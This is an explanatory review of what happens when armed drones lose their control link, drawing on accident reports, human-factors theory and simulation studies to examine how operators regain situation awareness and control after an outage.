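# When an armed drone loses its signal: operator control, situation awareness and the return to control

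## How an armed drone loses its signal and what it does next

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon and explodes on its target. A person flies or supervises it remotely, perhaps from ten kilometres away or from an air base on another continent. The operator receives information from the drone and sends it commands over a radio or satellite connection, which can be broken by enemy jamming, hills, faulty equipment or mistakes. While the connection is down, software aboard the drone flies it according to preset rules. When the connection returns, seconds or hours later, the operator has to take charge of an aircraft that has moved, over a scene that may have changed. Sometimes the operator must also take charge of a weapon already on its way to a target.

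### The control link

That connection is the control link, which has two halves. The uplink carries commands to the drone, including steering and, as the textbook chapter *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency* points out, the order to release whatever the drone carries. The downlink carries video and status data, such as speed and height, back to the operator.

*Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs's survey of the field from the pilot's side, puts the signal delay, or latency, between pilot and drone at about a tenth of a second each way through a nearby ground antenna, and at a second or more for the round trip by satellite. The picture on the pilot's screen is therefore always slightly old. Steering a large drone by hand over a satellite link would be very difficult, so nearly all such aircraft have automation that keeps them flying while the pilot gives instructions and watches.

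A lost link is an interruption of the control link that leaves the operator unable to command the drone. The operator's remaining capabilities depend on whether the uplink to the drone or the downlink from it failed.

If only the uplink fails, the operator can still see what the drone is doing but cannot control it. In September 2020 an MQ-9A Reaper, a large American armed drone, lost its uplink while still rolling down the runway after landing in Kuwait. Another crew had just tried to launch a second Reaper on the same frequency. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*, the aircraft turned left uncontrollably and ran off the runway. A crew in that position can still warn other people if its downlink is working.

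If only the downlink fails, the operator can still send commands but can't see their effect, which makes this failure more treacherous. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) describes such a case from March 2016, involving a Predator, the Reaper's smaller forerunner. The crew's console locked up and both halves of the link went down. The crew switched to the second console, the link returned for five to seven seconds, and then the data stopped again. They concluded that both halves had failed again and that the drone was flying its emergency route home. In fact the uplink had recovered, so strictly speaking the link was no longer lost. The drone was receiving commands from the second console, whose throttle lever was at idle, and it left the emergency route and descended until it hit the ground. The investigators found that the crew had no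 reasonably discernible sign that commands were still getting through.

When both halves of the link are lost, the operator can neither command the drone nor see what it is doing. The operator has only the last picture, the drone's programmed plan and whatever other people can see. In the 2016 case, air traffic control still had the Predator on radar, heading northwest, about eight minutes after the crew changed consoles.

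### Why the link fails

Accounts of the war in Ukraine attribute lost signals mainly to jamming. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports a count kept during six months with a Ukrainian team that flew FPV ("first-person view") drones, small machines that a pilot flies through live video from the drone's own camera, often with an explosive charge aboard. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of the team's sorties. Jammers that the team's own side switched on without warning brought down about another 3 percent, and interference from other drones at least 3 percent more. These figures come from one team in one sector with heavy fighting, and Jajcay thinks the 31 percent could have been lower if commanders had not sometimes insisted on flights into areas where jammers were almost certainly running.

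A drone can also lose its signal when it flies low, because obstacles near the ground start to interrupt the radio path and a tall building or hill can block it completely. For FPV pilots, this happens when they most need control, since most attacks end at ground level. Pilots who fly larger aircraft through a ground antenna plan around the problem with coverage maps that show where terrain blocks the signal.

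Faults and errors can also break the link, and the two are hard to separate. Hobbs lists flying out of range, choosing the wrong frequency, manoeuvring abruptly, knocking out a plug and getting locked out by a screen lock. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Weak Link* summarises a Predator crash in April 2015 that had several causes. The pilot stayed on the default "wake-up" frequency instead of changing to the assigned one, the ground transmitter was badly degraded without the crew realising, and two other ground terminals were operating on the same or a similar frequency.

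A satellite network failure disconnects many crews at once. In July 2025, a software failure took down Starlink, the satellite internet service Ukrainian forces rely on, for two and a half hours. The Standard's *Ukraine says Starlinks global outage hit its military communications* quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, as writing that units flew combat missions without a video feed. Brovdi did not specify whether pilots lost their own video or only the stream to headquarters failed. A network's owner can also cut off users deliberately. In February 2026, Russian units lost Starlink service after Elon Musk cut them off at Kyiv's request, as Russian military bloggers complained in The Moscow Times' *Pro-War Bloggers Report Starlink Outage on Ukrainian Front Line* (2026).

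Knowing which of these has happened would help the operator, because the causes last for different lengths of time and call for different remedies. A drone behind a hill may regain its signal if it climbs, but a jammer may stay on for hours. The first symptom is usually the same, a snowy or frozen picture or a warning that data has stopped, so an operator wearing goggles probably can't easily tell a hill from a jammer. Enemy jamming comes without warning, and Jajcay describes Ukrainian infantry switching on portable jammers at the sound of any drone, friendly or not. Investigators can't always find the cause either, even with months to look. After another Predator loss in 2017, the U.S. Air Force concluded only that, for unknown reasons, the link had failed and the crew could not restore it. Hobbs knew of no published research on how best to keep pilots aware of the state of their link.

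### Three classes of armed drone

How much an interruption matters depends heavily on the type of drone. Armed drones fall roughly into three classes: large remotely piloted aircraft such as the Reaper, FPV drones, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they or their operators find a target, then dive into it. The Reaper figures below are from Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) gives ranges for the anti-tank and anti-personnel loitering munitions it surveyed. The information on FPV drones is from Jajcay.

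| | Large remotely piloted aircraft (MQ-9 Reaper) | Loitering munition | FPV drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from operator | Often another continent, by satellite | Up to 5–50 km, depending on type | Up to about 10 km |
| Crew | Pilot and sensor operator in a ground station | Operator, for small types close to the fighting | Operator in video goggles, with a navigator |
| Time | 27 hours in the air, 34 in the extended-range version | 15 minutes to 6 hours in the air | About 15 minutes from request to strike, in good conditions |

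A Reaper with most of its fuel left can circle for hours while technicians look for the fault. AeroVironment's product page for the *Switchblade 300 Block 20*, one of the smallest loitering munitions, lists a loiter time of about 10 to 15 minutes, so a long outage can outlast the flight. An FPV drone in its final approach has only seconds to regain its signal. It cannot really hover or linger, and the ones Jajcay flew could not find their own way home because they had no compass, satellite navigation or inertial navigation.

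Operators also work in different surroundings. A Reaper crew sits in a control station, typically in the United States. Bode and Watts contrast the tidy desks in manufacturers' advertising with a soldier who carries a loitering munition in a backpack and uses it under the stress and danger of the front line.

### What the drone does on its own

Most signal interruptions are short, so larger drones have a timer that keeps them from abandoning a mission at each one. Until the timer runs out, the drone keeps flying on the last command it received. It then begins a preset response chosen by the crew or the manufacturer. There are five main kinds of lost-link behaviour.

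A drone that loses its signal may circle or hold near where it was, sometimes climbing to find the signal again. *Loss of RPIC Control Station Link*, DroneUp's civil manual for delivery drones, describes an outbound aircraft holding above the delivery point until its battery runs low. The operator announces the failure, writes down the last known position and tries to reconnect. If the link returns within 45 seconds, the operator continues the mission.

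Large drones that lose their signal usually return to base, because a short-range antenna there can pick them up again. *UAS Contingency Management* (Fern, Rorie and Shively) modelled two versions of this procedure then in use. In one, the drone turns back a minute after losing its signal, and in the other it waits eight minutes. The operator has to tell air traffic control and prepare to receive an aircraft that is still armed. By the time it returns, the crew can no longer see what they had been watching.

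A drone that loses its signal may continue along its planned route, and the operator can then estimate its position from the clock. Some pilots deliberately make the drone do this. One told Hobbs and colleagues that an aircraft kept losing its link and turning for home, which wasted fuel, until the pilot set the timer that delays the turn to run almost as long as the whole mission.

A drone that loses its link may land or crash. A U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) glossary, reproduced in 123ATC's *Lost Link Procedure*, requires "flight termination" if the crew cannot re-establish the link. Drones can also crash unintentionally. In July 2011 a Predator over Afghanistan lost its downlink and presumably crashed with a Hellfire missile aboard, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*. In either case, someone has to find the wreck, which may contain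 live explosives.

**Continue to a locked target.** Before the signal fails, the operator locks the drone onto an object by marking it in the camera image. Terminal guidance, the software that steers the last part of the flight, then follows that object without further commands. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports locks from up to 2 km away in the best conditions and about 1 km on average in combat. By August 2026, 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) was describing growing Ukrainian use of drones that finish an attack after being jammed. Unless the link returns before impact, the operator cannot intervene, so they have to make every judgement about the target before losing the signal.

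A basic FPV drone has none of these programmes, so it falls out of the sky when a jammer cuts its signal. Pilots who expect to lose the signal near the ground sometimes fly the drone higher, point it at the target and let inertia carry it, which is considerably less precise.

Even a well-equipped drone may not do what its crew expects. Under the FAA's definition of a lost link, reprinted in PilotsCafe's *Lost Link (LL)*, the aircraft performs "a predictable or planned maneuver". Fern and colleagues cite exceptions, including a Fire Scout helicopter drone that flew into restricted airspace around Washington in 2010. A Predator that lost its satellite link over Turkey in August 2017 never attempted its emergency mission before it crashed, according to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019). An operator who has lost both halves of the link can only guess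 that the drone is on its way home, though the guess is usually right.

### Five phases of an interruption

Hobbs divides a lost-link event into three stages: the drone flies on under its last command, then follows its preset procedure, and finally returns to the pilot's control. Adding a stage for the time before the loss and splitting the last stage in two helps describe the event from the operator's point of view.

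1. *Normal control.* The link works. The operator's duties include keeping the preset behaviour up to date, as often as every ten minutes on some flights, because a route that was safe at take-off may later lead into a hillside.
2. *Loss.* The link breaks and the drone carries on with its last command while the timer runs. If the link returns in time, no preset behaviour begins.
3. *Outage.* Handover has taken place: the onboard software is flying the preset behaviour.
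4. *Reconnection.* The signal is back, but the operator has not yet worked out where the drone is, what it is doing or what has changed below.
5. *Return of control.* The operator takes over from the software and gives commands based on the present situation.

Reconnection should be treated as a separate phase because restoring the link does not guarantee that the operator is ready to control the drone. In the April 2015 crash, the link dropped during take-off while the pilot was holding right rudder to correct a drift. A sensor operator was slow to carry out the step that stops old commands from reaching the drone. The signal came back briefly, the rudder command went through, and the Predator steered towards the edge of the runway.

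### Situation awareness and the loop

At reconnection, the operator lacks situation awareness. Human-factors researchers, following Mica Endsley, divide it into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. At the first level, a drone operator sees a lorry and two people on a road. At the second, the operator understands that the lorry has broken down and that the two people are repairing it. At the third, the operator expects a bus coming up the road to stop beside them within the minute. Under the FAA's definition, the downlink provides situational awareness to the pilot. This overstates the downlink's role, because it supplies material only for the first level. The operator has to build the other two, which fade during an outage.

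A second set of terms describes the operator's part in the system. An operator *in the loop* must act for the system to proceed, like an FPV pilot who steers by hand all the way to the target. An operator *on the loop* watches the system and can stop it. A soldier who has sent a Switchblade 600 towards a target is on the loop, because the munition has a "wave-off" feature for aborting the mission (Seapower, 2020). The term is often narrower when applied to weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition that covers only robots able to select their own targets under a person who can override them. An operator *out of the loop* can neither watch the system nor stop it. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, which searches an area for radar signals. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes it as able to home in on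 a signal and destroy the radar without immediate supervision.

These positions can change while a weapon is in use. When the uplink fails, the FPV pilot immediately goes from in the loop to out of it, and so does the soldier with the Switchblade, whose wave-off command no longer arrives. The Predator crew of 2016, by contrast, believed they were out of the loop while the drone was still flying on their console's settings.

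## Theory of why operators lose awareness and regain it slowly

When the link returns, the operator has a live picture and working controls but still needs time before doing anything useful with them. Four lines of theory offer explanations for this delay. Mica Endsley's work on situation awareness, Lisanne Bainbridge's essay on automation, and Nadine Sarter and David Woods's research on autopilot modes all concern people who supervise machines. The fourth, by Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton, concerns memory and applies to anyone who resumes a task after an interruption. None of the four was developed to explain lost links, so they fit some phases of a lost link better than others.

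### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who step in after automation has been doing a task work more slowly and make more mistakes than people who were doing it all along. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, writes that operators are slow to detect that something has gone wrong, and then slow to regain an understanding of what the automation is doing and take over by hand. In terms of the three levels of situation awareness, they have to perceive the scene again and work out what it means before they can project how it will change, and any decision about a moving target depends on that projection.

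Endsley gives three reasons why operators of automated systems lose awareness. People watch a reliable machine less closely. Automation changes the information that reaches them, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. And someone who only watches takes in information more passively than someone who has to act on it. Endsley calls the result the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be ready when they are needed.

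When a link is lost, these causes affect different operators very differently. An FPV pilot steering by hand is fully engaged until the picture breaks up, so the delay comes mainly from lost information rather than inattention. A Reaper crew that has watched one building for several hours may be affected by all three causes, and may have been losing track of the scene before the link failed.

An operator can lose awareness without noticing. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*, describe how a pilot's mental model can drift from reality while the pilot keeps fitting new events into it. Eventually an event doesn't fit, the model collapses, and the pilot rebuilds it in a hurry, if there is time. In a total outage the drift is unavoidable, but the operator knows that the picture is old. A partial outage can mislead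 the operator about the link itself, as it did the Predator crew in 2016.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes engineers who consider human operators unreliable and try to remove them from the system. The engineers automate what they can and leave operators the tasks they could not automate, chiefly handling abnormal conditions, so operators face the hardest cases with the least practice.

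Manual skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while a novice overshoots, waits to see the effect and corrects again. An experienced operator who has spent months monitoring the process may have become a novice without noticing. Knowledge of how to diagnose a fault fades in the same way, because people can quickly recall only what they use often.

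A lost link also damages the operator's running sense of the process, which is more short-lived than manual skill. According to Bainbridge, this sense consists of predictions and decisions already made, which take time to build up. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Anyone who has to act sooner acts on minimum information. This part of the argument fits drones best, because FPV pilots steer by hand on every sortie and are unlikely to lose their manual skill, but they lose the running sense of the process as completely as anyone else.

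Bainbridge also sorted failures by speed. A person can handle a failure if the process can run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, well-drilled responses may give the operator more time. A failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. An aircraft can't be switched off in the air, so preset lost-link behaviour keeps it stable in the meantime. But this doesn't help with judgements about the target, which on Bainbridge's reasoning an operator can't be expected to make afresh in a few seconds.

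*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that the field tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though training, procedures and automation would hardly work without it. Hobbs's pilot who reset the lost-link timer is a fair example of useful variation, but the change also meant that the drone would fly on for much longer without anyone in command.

### Mode confusion

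Mode confusion occurs when an operator acts on a wrong belief about which mode the system is in. Autopilots have many modes and can change from one to another without a command from the pilot. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, cites Sarter and Woods (1995) for the finding that operators often miss such changes and then can't make sense of what the system is doing. In another study cited in the review, pilots noticed an unexpected mode change in only 1 of 32 cases.

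Thirty-two cases is a small sample, and those pilots had no particular reason to expect a mode change. A drone crew that has lost its link expects one but can't see it happen, so it can only estimate from the clock which mode the drone is in.

Reconnection adds a further uncertainty, over whether the drone is now obeying the console. The 2016 crew got this wrong.

The out-of-the-loop problem tends to make operators slow because they know too little, whereas mode confusion may lead them to take the wrong action immediately because they are confident about the wrong mode. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a paper on supervising fleets of inspection drones, still names these two problems as the key failures when control is transferred.

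### Resuming an interrupted task

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, treat an intention, such as following a lorry as far as the bridge, as an ordinary memory that competes with other memories. Whichever is most active at a given moment directs behaviour. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, use a simplified formula for this:

activation = ln(n / √T)

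Here *n* is the number of times the person has recalled the memory, and *T* is the time since it formed. If a pilot formed an intention ten seconds ago and has since recalled it 20 times, its activation is about 1.84. After eight seconds without recall it falls to 1.55, and after another eight to 1.37, so the decay is fastest at the start. The formula works reasonably well for periods of up to a few tens of seconds.

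Meanwhile the operator has a newer goal, which is to get the link back. If the theory is right, that goal will keep directing behaviour after the video returns, and the operator will still be thinking about frequencies and antennas until a cue revives the old intention. A cue works only if it is present both when the person breaks off and when they resume. Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people solving simple puzzles and found that they resumed more slowly if the visual cues had changed during the break. If a drone has flown on for a minute, its view will nearly always have changed when the video returns.

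Longer interruptions slow the return to a task, but only slightly. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, had students programme a simulated video recorder and repeatedly switched them to tracking a moving target. The students took longer to resume as the interruptions lengthened from 3 to 13 seconds, and the increase began to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. The fitted curve gives a delay of about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption and 1.8 seconds after a 58-second one. These are short delays, but the recorder did not change while the students were away from it.

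A battlefield changes during an interruption, so St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, extend the memory account to changing scenes. They describe four stages: preparing for the interruption, recalling the task, detecting what has changed, and working out what the changes mean. They regard the third stage as the neglected one. People are very poor at spotting changes after even a brief break in viewing, which is known as change blindness. In tests with a display of military air traffic, people without any aid missed as many as 48 percent of significant changes during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds. They also missed 30 percent while watching continuously, so the interruption accounts for only part of the problem.

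Applied to a drone that loses its link, the four accounts lead to these expectations:

| Phase | Out-of-the-loop problem | Ironies of automation | Mode confusion | Memory for goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal control | Attention drifts if the drone mostly flies itself | Skills fade from disuse | Operator forgets which preset behaviour is loaded | Regular use keeps the goal active |
| Loss | Operator notices late | Operator must diagnose an unusual fault | Operator can't see when the timer runs out | Operator has no time to fix a cue in memory |
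| Outage | Projections run on uncorrected | Running picture goes stale | Operator guesses the mode from the clock | Goal fades, and repairing the link displaces it |
| Reconnection | Operator is slow to perceive and understand | A hurried operator acts on minimum information | Operator sends commands suited to another mode | First action comes late, and later still if the view has changed |
| Return of control | Poor anticipation until the operator can project again | Clumsy steering and overcorrection | Drone responds in unexpected ways | Operator skips or repeats steps |

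### What distance adds

Pilots in a cockpit can still feel the aircraft turn and hear the engine change if a screen goes blank, but a remote operator who loses the downlink has no such cues. McCarley and Wickens, in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, attribute the special difficulties of uncrewed flight mainly to the operator not being on board. In their example, a remote operator relying on the autopilot may not notice ice on the wings, even though it changes how the aircraft handles.

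The camera also has a narrow view, which removes the surroundings that people use to judge their own movement. The operator has to turn the camera to see what peripheral vision would normally show. After an outage, the operator therefore has to search just to perceive what is there, because the target, or someone who has walked towards it, may be just outside the frame.

Latency slows the search. McCarley and Wickens describe a "go-and-wait strategy" that operators use when feedback is slow or jerky, in which they make a movement, wait for the picture to catch up and then make another. Over a satellite link with a one-second round trip, five such movements take at least five seconds, not counting time to think.

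A frozen last frame is a more insidious problem. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but a video feed that stops on a clear image gives no obvious sign of failure. How long the operator mistakes it for live video depends on what the drone was doing. At attack speed the ground should be rushing past, so a pilot will see almost at once that the picture has stopped. A drone hovering over an empty yard sends much the same image from one minute to the next, so its operator may not notice the freeze until something that should move doesn't. Until then, the operator doesn't feel out of the loop, and will probably underestimate how long the outage has lasted.

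### Sudden loss and planned handover

Crews on long flights also give up control on purpose, for instance at the end of a shift. The outgoing crew can warn the next one, brief them on the aircraft and the people below, and agree on the moment of transfer. None of this happens when a link fails suddenly. Control passes to the software when the timer expires and may pass back as soon as the signal returns, whether or not the operator is ready.

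Trafton and colleagues measured how much a warning before an interruption helps people resume a task. Seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory planned simulated tank missions, and the computer interrupted each of them 30 times, for about 30 seconds each time, to have them classify aircraft. Eight of them got an eight-second warning, during which the keyboard and mouse were frozen, so they could prepare only by thinking. The other nine got no warning. Those with a warning showed signs of preparing for an average of 13.5 of the 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for the rest. In the first 20-minute session, people who had been warned resumed planning about four seconds faster. By the second session the difference was no longer reliable, because the people without a warning had improved.

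With so few participants, the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern is more useful. Eight seconds of warning is a lot to require for a saving of four seconds. However, the researchers' model implies that one or two seconds of warning would work as well, and an alert pilot might get that much if the picture breaks up before it vanishes. A pilot about to descend behind a ridge can prepare even earlier because the signal loss is predictable, but jamming usually gives no chance to prepare.

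The effect of practice is also encouraging, but it may not help the pilots who lose the link most often. An FPV pilot whose drone crashes whenever it is jammed gets no practice at taking back control. It is also unclear what a drone operator should memorise. About 79 percent of the preparations Trafton and colleagues recorded referred to something visible on the screen, and a drone's screen will show something else by the time the link returns.

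### A time budget and a stale picture

In an illustrative case, a drone with terminal guidance is flying at 25 metres per second towards a locked target 300 metres away, so it will arrive in 12 seconds. The link fails for eight seconds. When the picture returns, the drone is 100 metres from the target, with four seconds left, and will still accept an order to abort.

Before the order can take effect, the operator has to get through several steps. Allow 0.2 seconds for latency in both directions through a nearby antenna, 1 second to notice that the picture is live again, 2 seconds to reorient, 1.5 seconds to decide and 0.5 seconds to act. That comes to 5.2 seconds, and the abort order would arrive 1.2 seconds after the explosion. In general:

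longest outage that still allows an abort = distance ÷ speed − (latency + noticing + reorienting + deciding + acting)

With these numbers, the longest tolerable outage is 6.8 seconds, which leaves the drone no room to turn away. The time needed to reorient is the least certain number. Monk and colleagues found delays of under two seconds with a static task, whereas Chen and colleagues cite work in which switching tasks slowed people in a simulated robot game by several seconds. If reorienting takes four seconds, the longest tolerable outage falls to 4.8 seconds. Removing latency altogether would gain the operator only a fifth of a second.

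The scene has also changed. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second can be about 11 metres from where the operator last saw them after eight seconds. If the operator doesn't know which way the person went, they could be anywhere in a circle of about 390 square metres, the area of one and a half tennis courts. By impact, 12 seconds after the link failed, a passer-by who was nearly 17 metres from the target in the last good frame could be standing next to it. The operator would have to see that person, understand where they were heading and call off the attack within the remaining four seconds.

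A large aircraft watching the same person might circle for ten minutes without a link. A satellite connection adds only a second or so of delay, and the crew could spend Bainbridge's quarter of an hour rebuilding their picture and still have hours of fuel left. But the person could by then be 840 metres away, somewhere in an area of about 2.2 square kilometres, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour could have gone more than eight kilometres. These are outer limits, since few people walk in a straight line for ten minutes. The crew's memory and the scene still go out of date at different rates: the delay in resuming a task had nearly levelled off in Monk and colleagues' data, which stop at about a minute, while the search area grows with the square of time. This outage is 75 times as long as the first, so the area is more than 5,000 times as large.

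The crew must also match objects in the present scene to those they remember, which St. John and Smallman call the correspondence problem. Someone in a dark coat near the gate may be the person they were watching or a neighbour. People can use closeness in position and similar appearance to match objects after a short gap, but they have to guess after a long one. Having time to check helps only if the crew sees a need to check, and people tend to overrate their ability to notice changes.

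### Limits of the theory

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks, and relied on other people's studies. The work on mode confusion comes largely from cockpits, and the memory experiments were done at desks. No one in those experiments wore goggles under shellfire or had to decide whether to kill someone. The steps probably occur in the same order for drone operators, but the time each step takes is probably different.

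FPV links fail often, so the theory's assumption of reliable automation fits front-line drones badly. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, in a recent statement of the out-of-the-loop problem, describes passive supervisors of automated systems that very rarely fail. A pilot who expects to lose the signal on every third flight has little reason to be complacent about it, so that part of the theory suits the crews of large aircraft better. Researchers have also had trouble measuring the effect, which *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* describes as still difficult to quantify after decades of research.

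The concept of situation awareness has critics. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models of individual awareness place it entirely in the operator's head and assume a true state of affairs against which to compare it. In a simulator, that true state is known, but after a real outage there may be no record of what happened on the ground. Good performance does not establish good awareness either, since an expert can do well with a poor grasp of the situation. It is also circular to infer lost awareness from a bad outcome and then use it to explain that outcome.

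The accounts are also hard to tell apart by response time alone, because they all predict a slow return. An operator who does nothing for six seconds after reconnection may be studying the scene, checking the mode, trying to remember the task or struggling with rusty skills. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) adds another possibility, that the operator's thoughts were already elsewhere.

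In a simulation, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) counted the time that drones spent waiting for a single operator, and listed reorientation, queues and lost awareness as separate sources of delay. Including all this waiting cut the predicted number of drones one person could handle by up to 67 percent, and lost awareness was the largest source of delay. That favours Endsley's account, at least for operators who divide their attention among several drones. A better test for an operator with one drone and a broken link would change one thing at a time. If the delay comes mainly from memory, a short warning should shorten it even when the scene has not changed. If it comes mainly from mode confusion, the warning should help little, but a clear indication of who is flying the drone should help a lot.

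## Experiments on losing the link and taking back control

To tell the four accounts apart, researchers would have to put drone crews in a simulator and interrupt their link. Most existing experiments are less direct. Some had people take over from automation in tasks without a drone. The simulations that did include a lost link mostly measured air traffic controllers, who direct other aircraft away from the drone but do not fly it. Several other studies put people in charge of a drone, vehicle or robot but did not interrupt the link.

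### Taking over from a machine

Endsley and Kiris (1995) ran the classic experiment, reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that weighed up the options. The program's role ranged from none, through giving advice, to making the choice itself. When it failed, participants had to decide alone. Those who had left everything to the program took longer over their decisions just after the failure. They perceived the situation about as well as the others but understood it less well, a loss at the second level of situation awareness. Those who had kept some part in the decision lost less of this understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that participants had been taking in information passively.

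The participants could always see the information, but an operator whose downlink fails receives none, so a lost link probably does more harm than the experiment showed. The passivity, however, applies more to a Reaper crew, or a soldier watching a loitering munition fly itself, than to an FPV pilot.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on automation. More automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but people were less aware of what was going on and did worse when the automation failed. These drawbacks were most likely to appear once the automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing or carrying out actions. Terminal guidance and preset lost-link behaviour are both well past that point.

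These results are hard to apply directly to drones because, in those experiments, the automation broke down and the person had to replace it. When a control link fails, the automation usually still works. The drone may be flying well without help when the link returns, and the operator's difficulty is finding out whether it needs any.

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take back control from an automated car. The drivers took a little under three seconds on average, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when the car alerted them by sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same session. They were slower when holding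 a phone or tablet.

In the time budget for a drone 12 seconds from its target, a three-second takeover would allow an outage of 8.8 seconds instead of 6.8, which is too generous. A driver looks up at a road in full view and only has to brake or steer. Driving studies usually measure the time to the first movement of the wheel or pedal, whether or not it was the right one. A drone operator sees the scene through a narrow camera view and has to judge a target before doing anything. The factors that speed up or slow down a takeover should apply to drone operators better than the times themselves do. An operator clicking through radio menus when the video comes back is in much the same position as a driver using a phone.

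### What a lost link does to air traffic controllers

Researchers at NASA and the FAA wanted to know whether drones could share airspace with passenger aircraft, so they built their lost-link simulations around air traffic controllers. When a drone loses its link, the controller can no longer ask its pilot to turn or climb and has to move the other aircraft instead.

Fern and colleagues recruited 12 retired controllers who averaged 25 years in approach control and had all worked the busy Los Angeles airspace that the simulation reproduced. Each ran ten 17-minute sessions in which one drone, modelled on a Predator, flew among airliners. In two sessions nothing went wrong. In the others, the drone either lost its link and turned for home after one minute or after eight, lost its link and kept to its planned course, or made an emergency landing after a drop in oil pressure.

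None of these events made a significant difference. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allow (3 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically) an average of 0.6 times per session, ranging from 0.46 in the emergency landings to 0.83 when the drone turned back after a minute. Workload, flight times and the time controllers took to accept aircraft from a neighbouring sector hardly changed. Controllers liked it best when the drone kept to its course, followed by the late turn, the early turn and finally the emergency landing.

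Fern and colleagues acknowledge that, with 12 controllers, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that there was none. The controllers were also unusually able and were accustomed to having slow police helicopters wander through their airspace. The study had no session without a drone for comparison. Most of the procedures tested were ones the FAA had already agreed to because they disturb traffic so little.

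Controllers who are new to drones do notice the extra work. The *Terminal* volume of *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of ten working approach controllers who had never handled a drone, in simulated airspace around Oakland, California. The controllers rated their workload at 5.2 out of 10 when prompted just after a lost-link drone entered their sector, compared with 3.9 at other times. The retired controllers had rated theirs only at the end of each session, which may have averaged out a brief rise like this.

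The most disruptive case in the Oakland simulation was a drone with an out-of-date plan. It lost its link when aircraft were due to land from one direction. The wind then changed, the airport switched to the other direction, and the drone flew its programmed approach against the traffic. About 20 aircraft departed in those sessions, compared with nearly 27 when the drone followed the normal arrival route, probably because controllers held aircraft on the ground until the drone had landed. Controllers also rated these sessions as less safe.

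Thompson and colleagues compared two ways for a drone to return just after takeoff. Controllers had eight breaches of separation when the drone turned straight back into the stream of arrivals, and five when it first flew one holding circuit. The circuit may give people time to make room, but the numbers are too small for a statistical test.

### How long controllers take to catch up

A second simulation by the same team comes closest to measuring a response time after a lost link (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020, the *En Route* volume of *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*). Ten working air traffic controllers managed high-altitude traffic, each alone at a position where an assistant would often help. Nine had dealt with drones before, mostly Predators and the larger, unarmed Global Hawk.

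When the drone lost its link, its transponder began to broadcast 7400, the code for a lost link. The controller learned the drone's new route one or four minutes later, and the drone turned onto it two or four minutes after that. Before the turn, the controller had to enter the route's seven elements into the air traffic computer so that controllers in neighbouring sectors would know where the drone was going.

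The route arrived in one of three ways: the drone's pilot read it out over the radio, a supervisor brought it on paper, or the computer displayed it ready to accept. The times below are measured from delivery, and the ratings are on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Source of the new route | First entry | Final, corrected entry | Workload due to the lost link | Overall awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone's pilot, by voice | 105 s | 228 s | 5.8 | 7.7 |
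| Supervisor, on paper | 43 s | 110 s | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Computer, on screen | 58 s | 63 s | 3.5 | 9.4 |

When the pilot read out the route, controllers needed nearly four minutes on average to enter it correctly. One of the simulated drones cruised at 214 knots and would have covered about 25 kilometres in that time. Many controllers finished only after the drone had turned, especially when they had just two minutes. If the pilot also takes four minutes to call, almost eight minutes pass between the lost-link signal and a correct entry.

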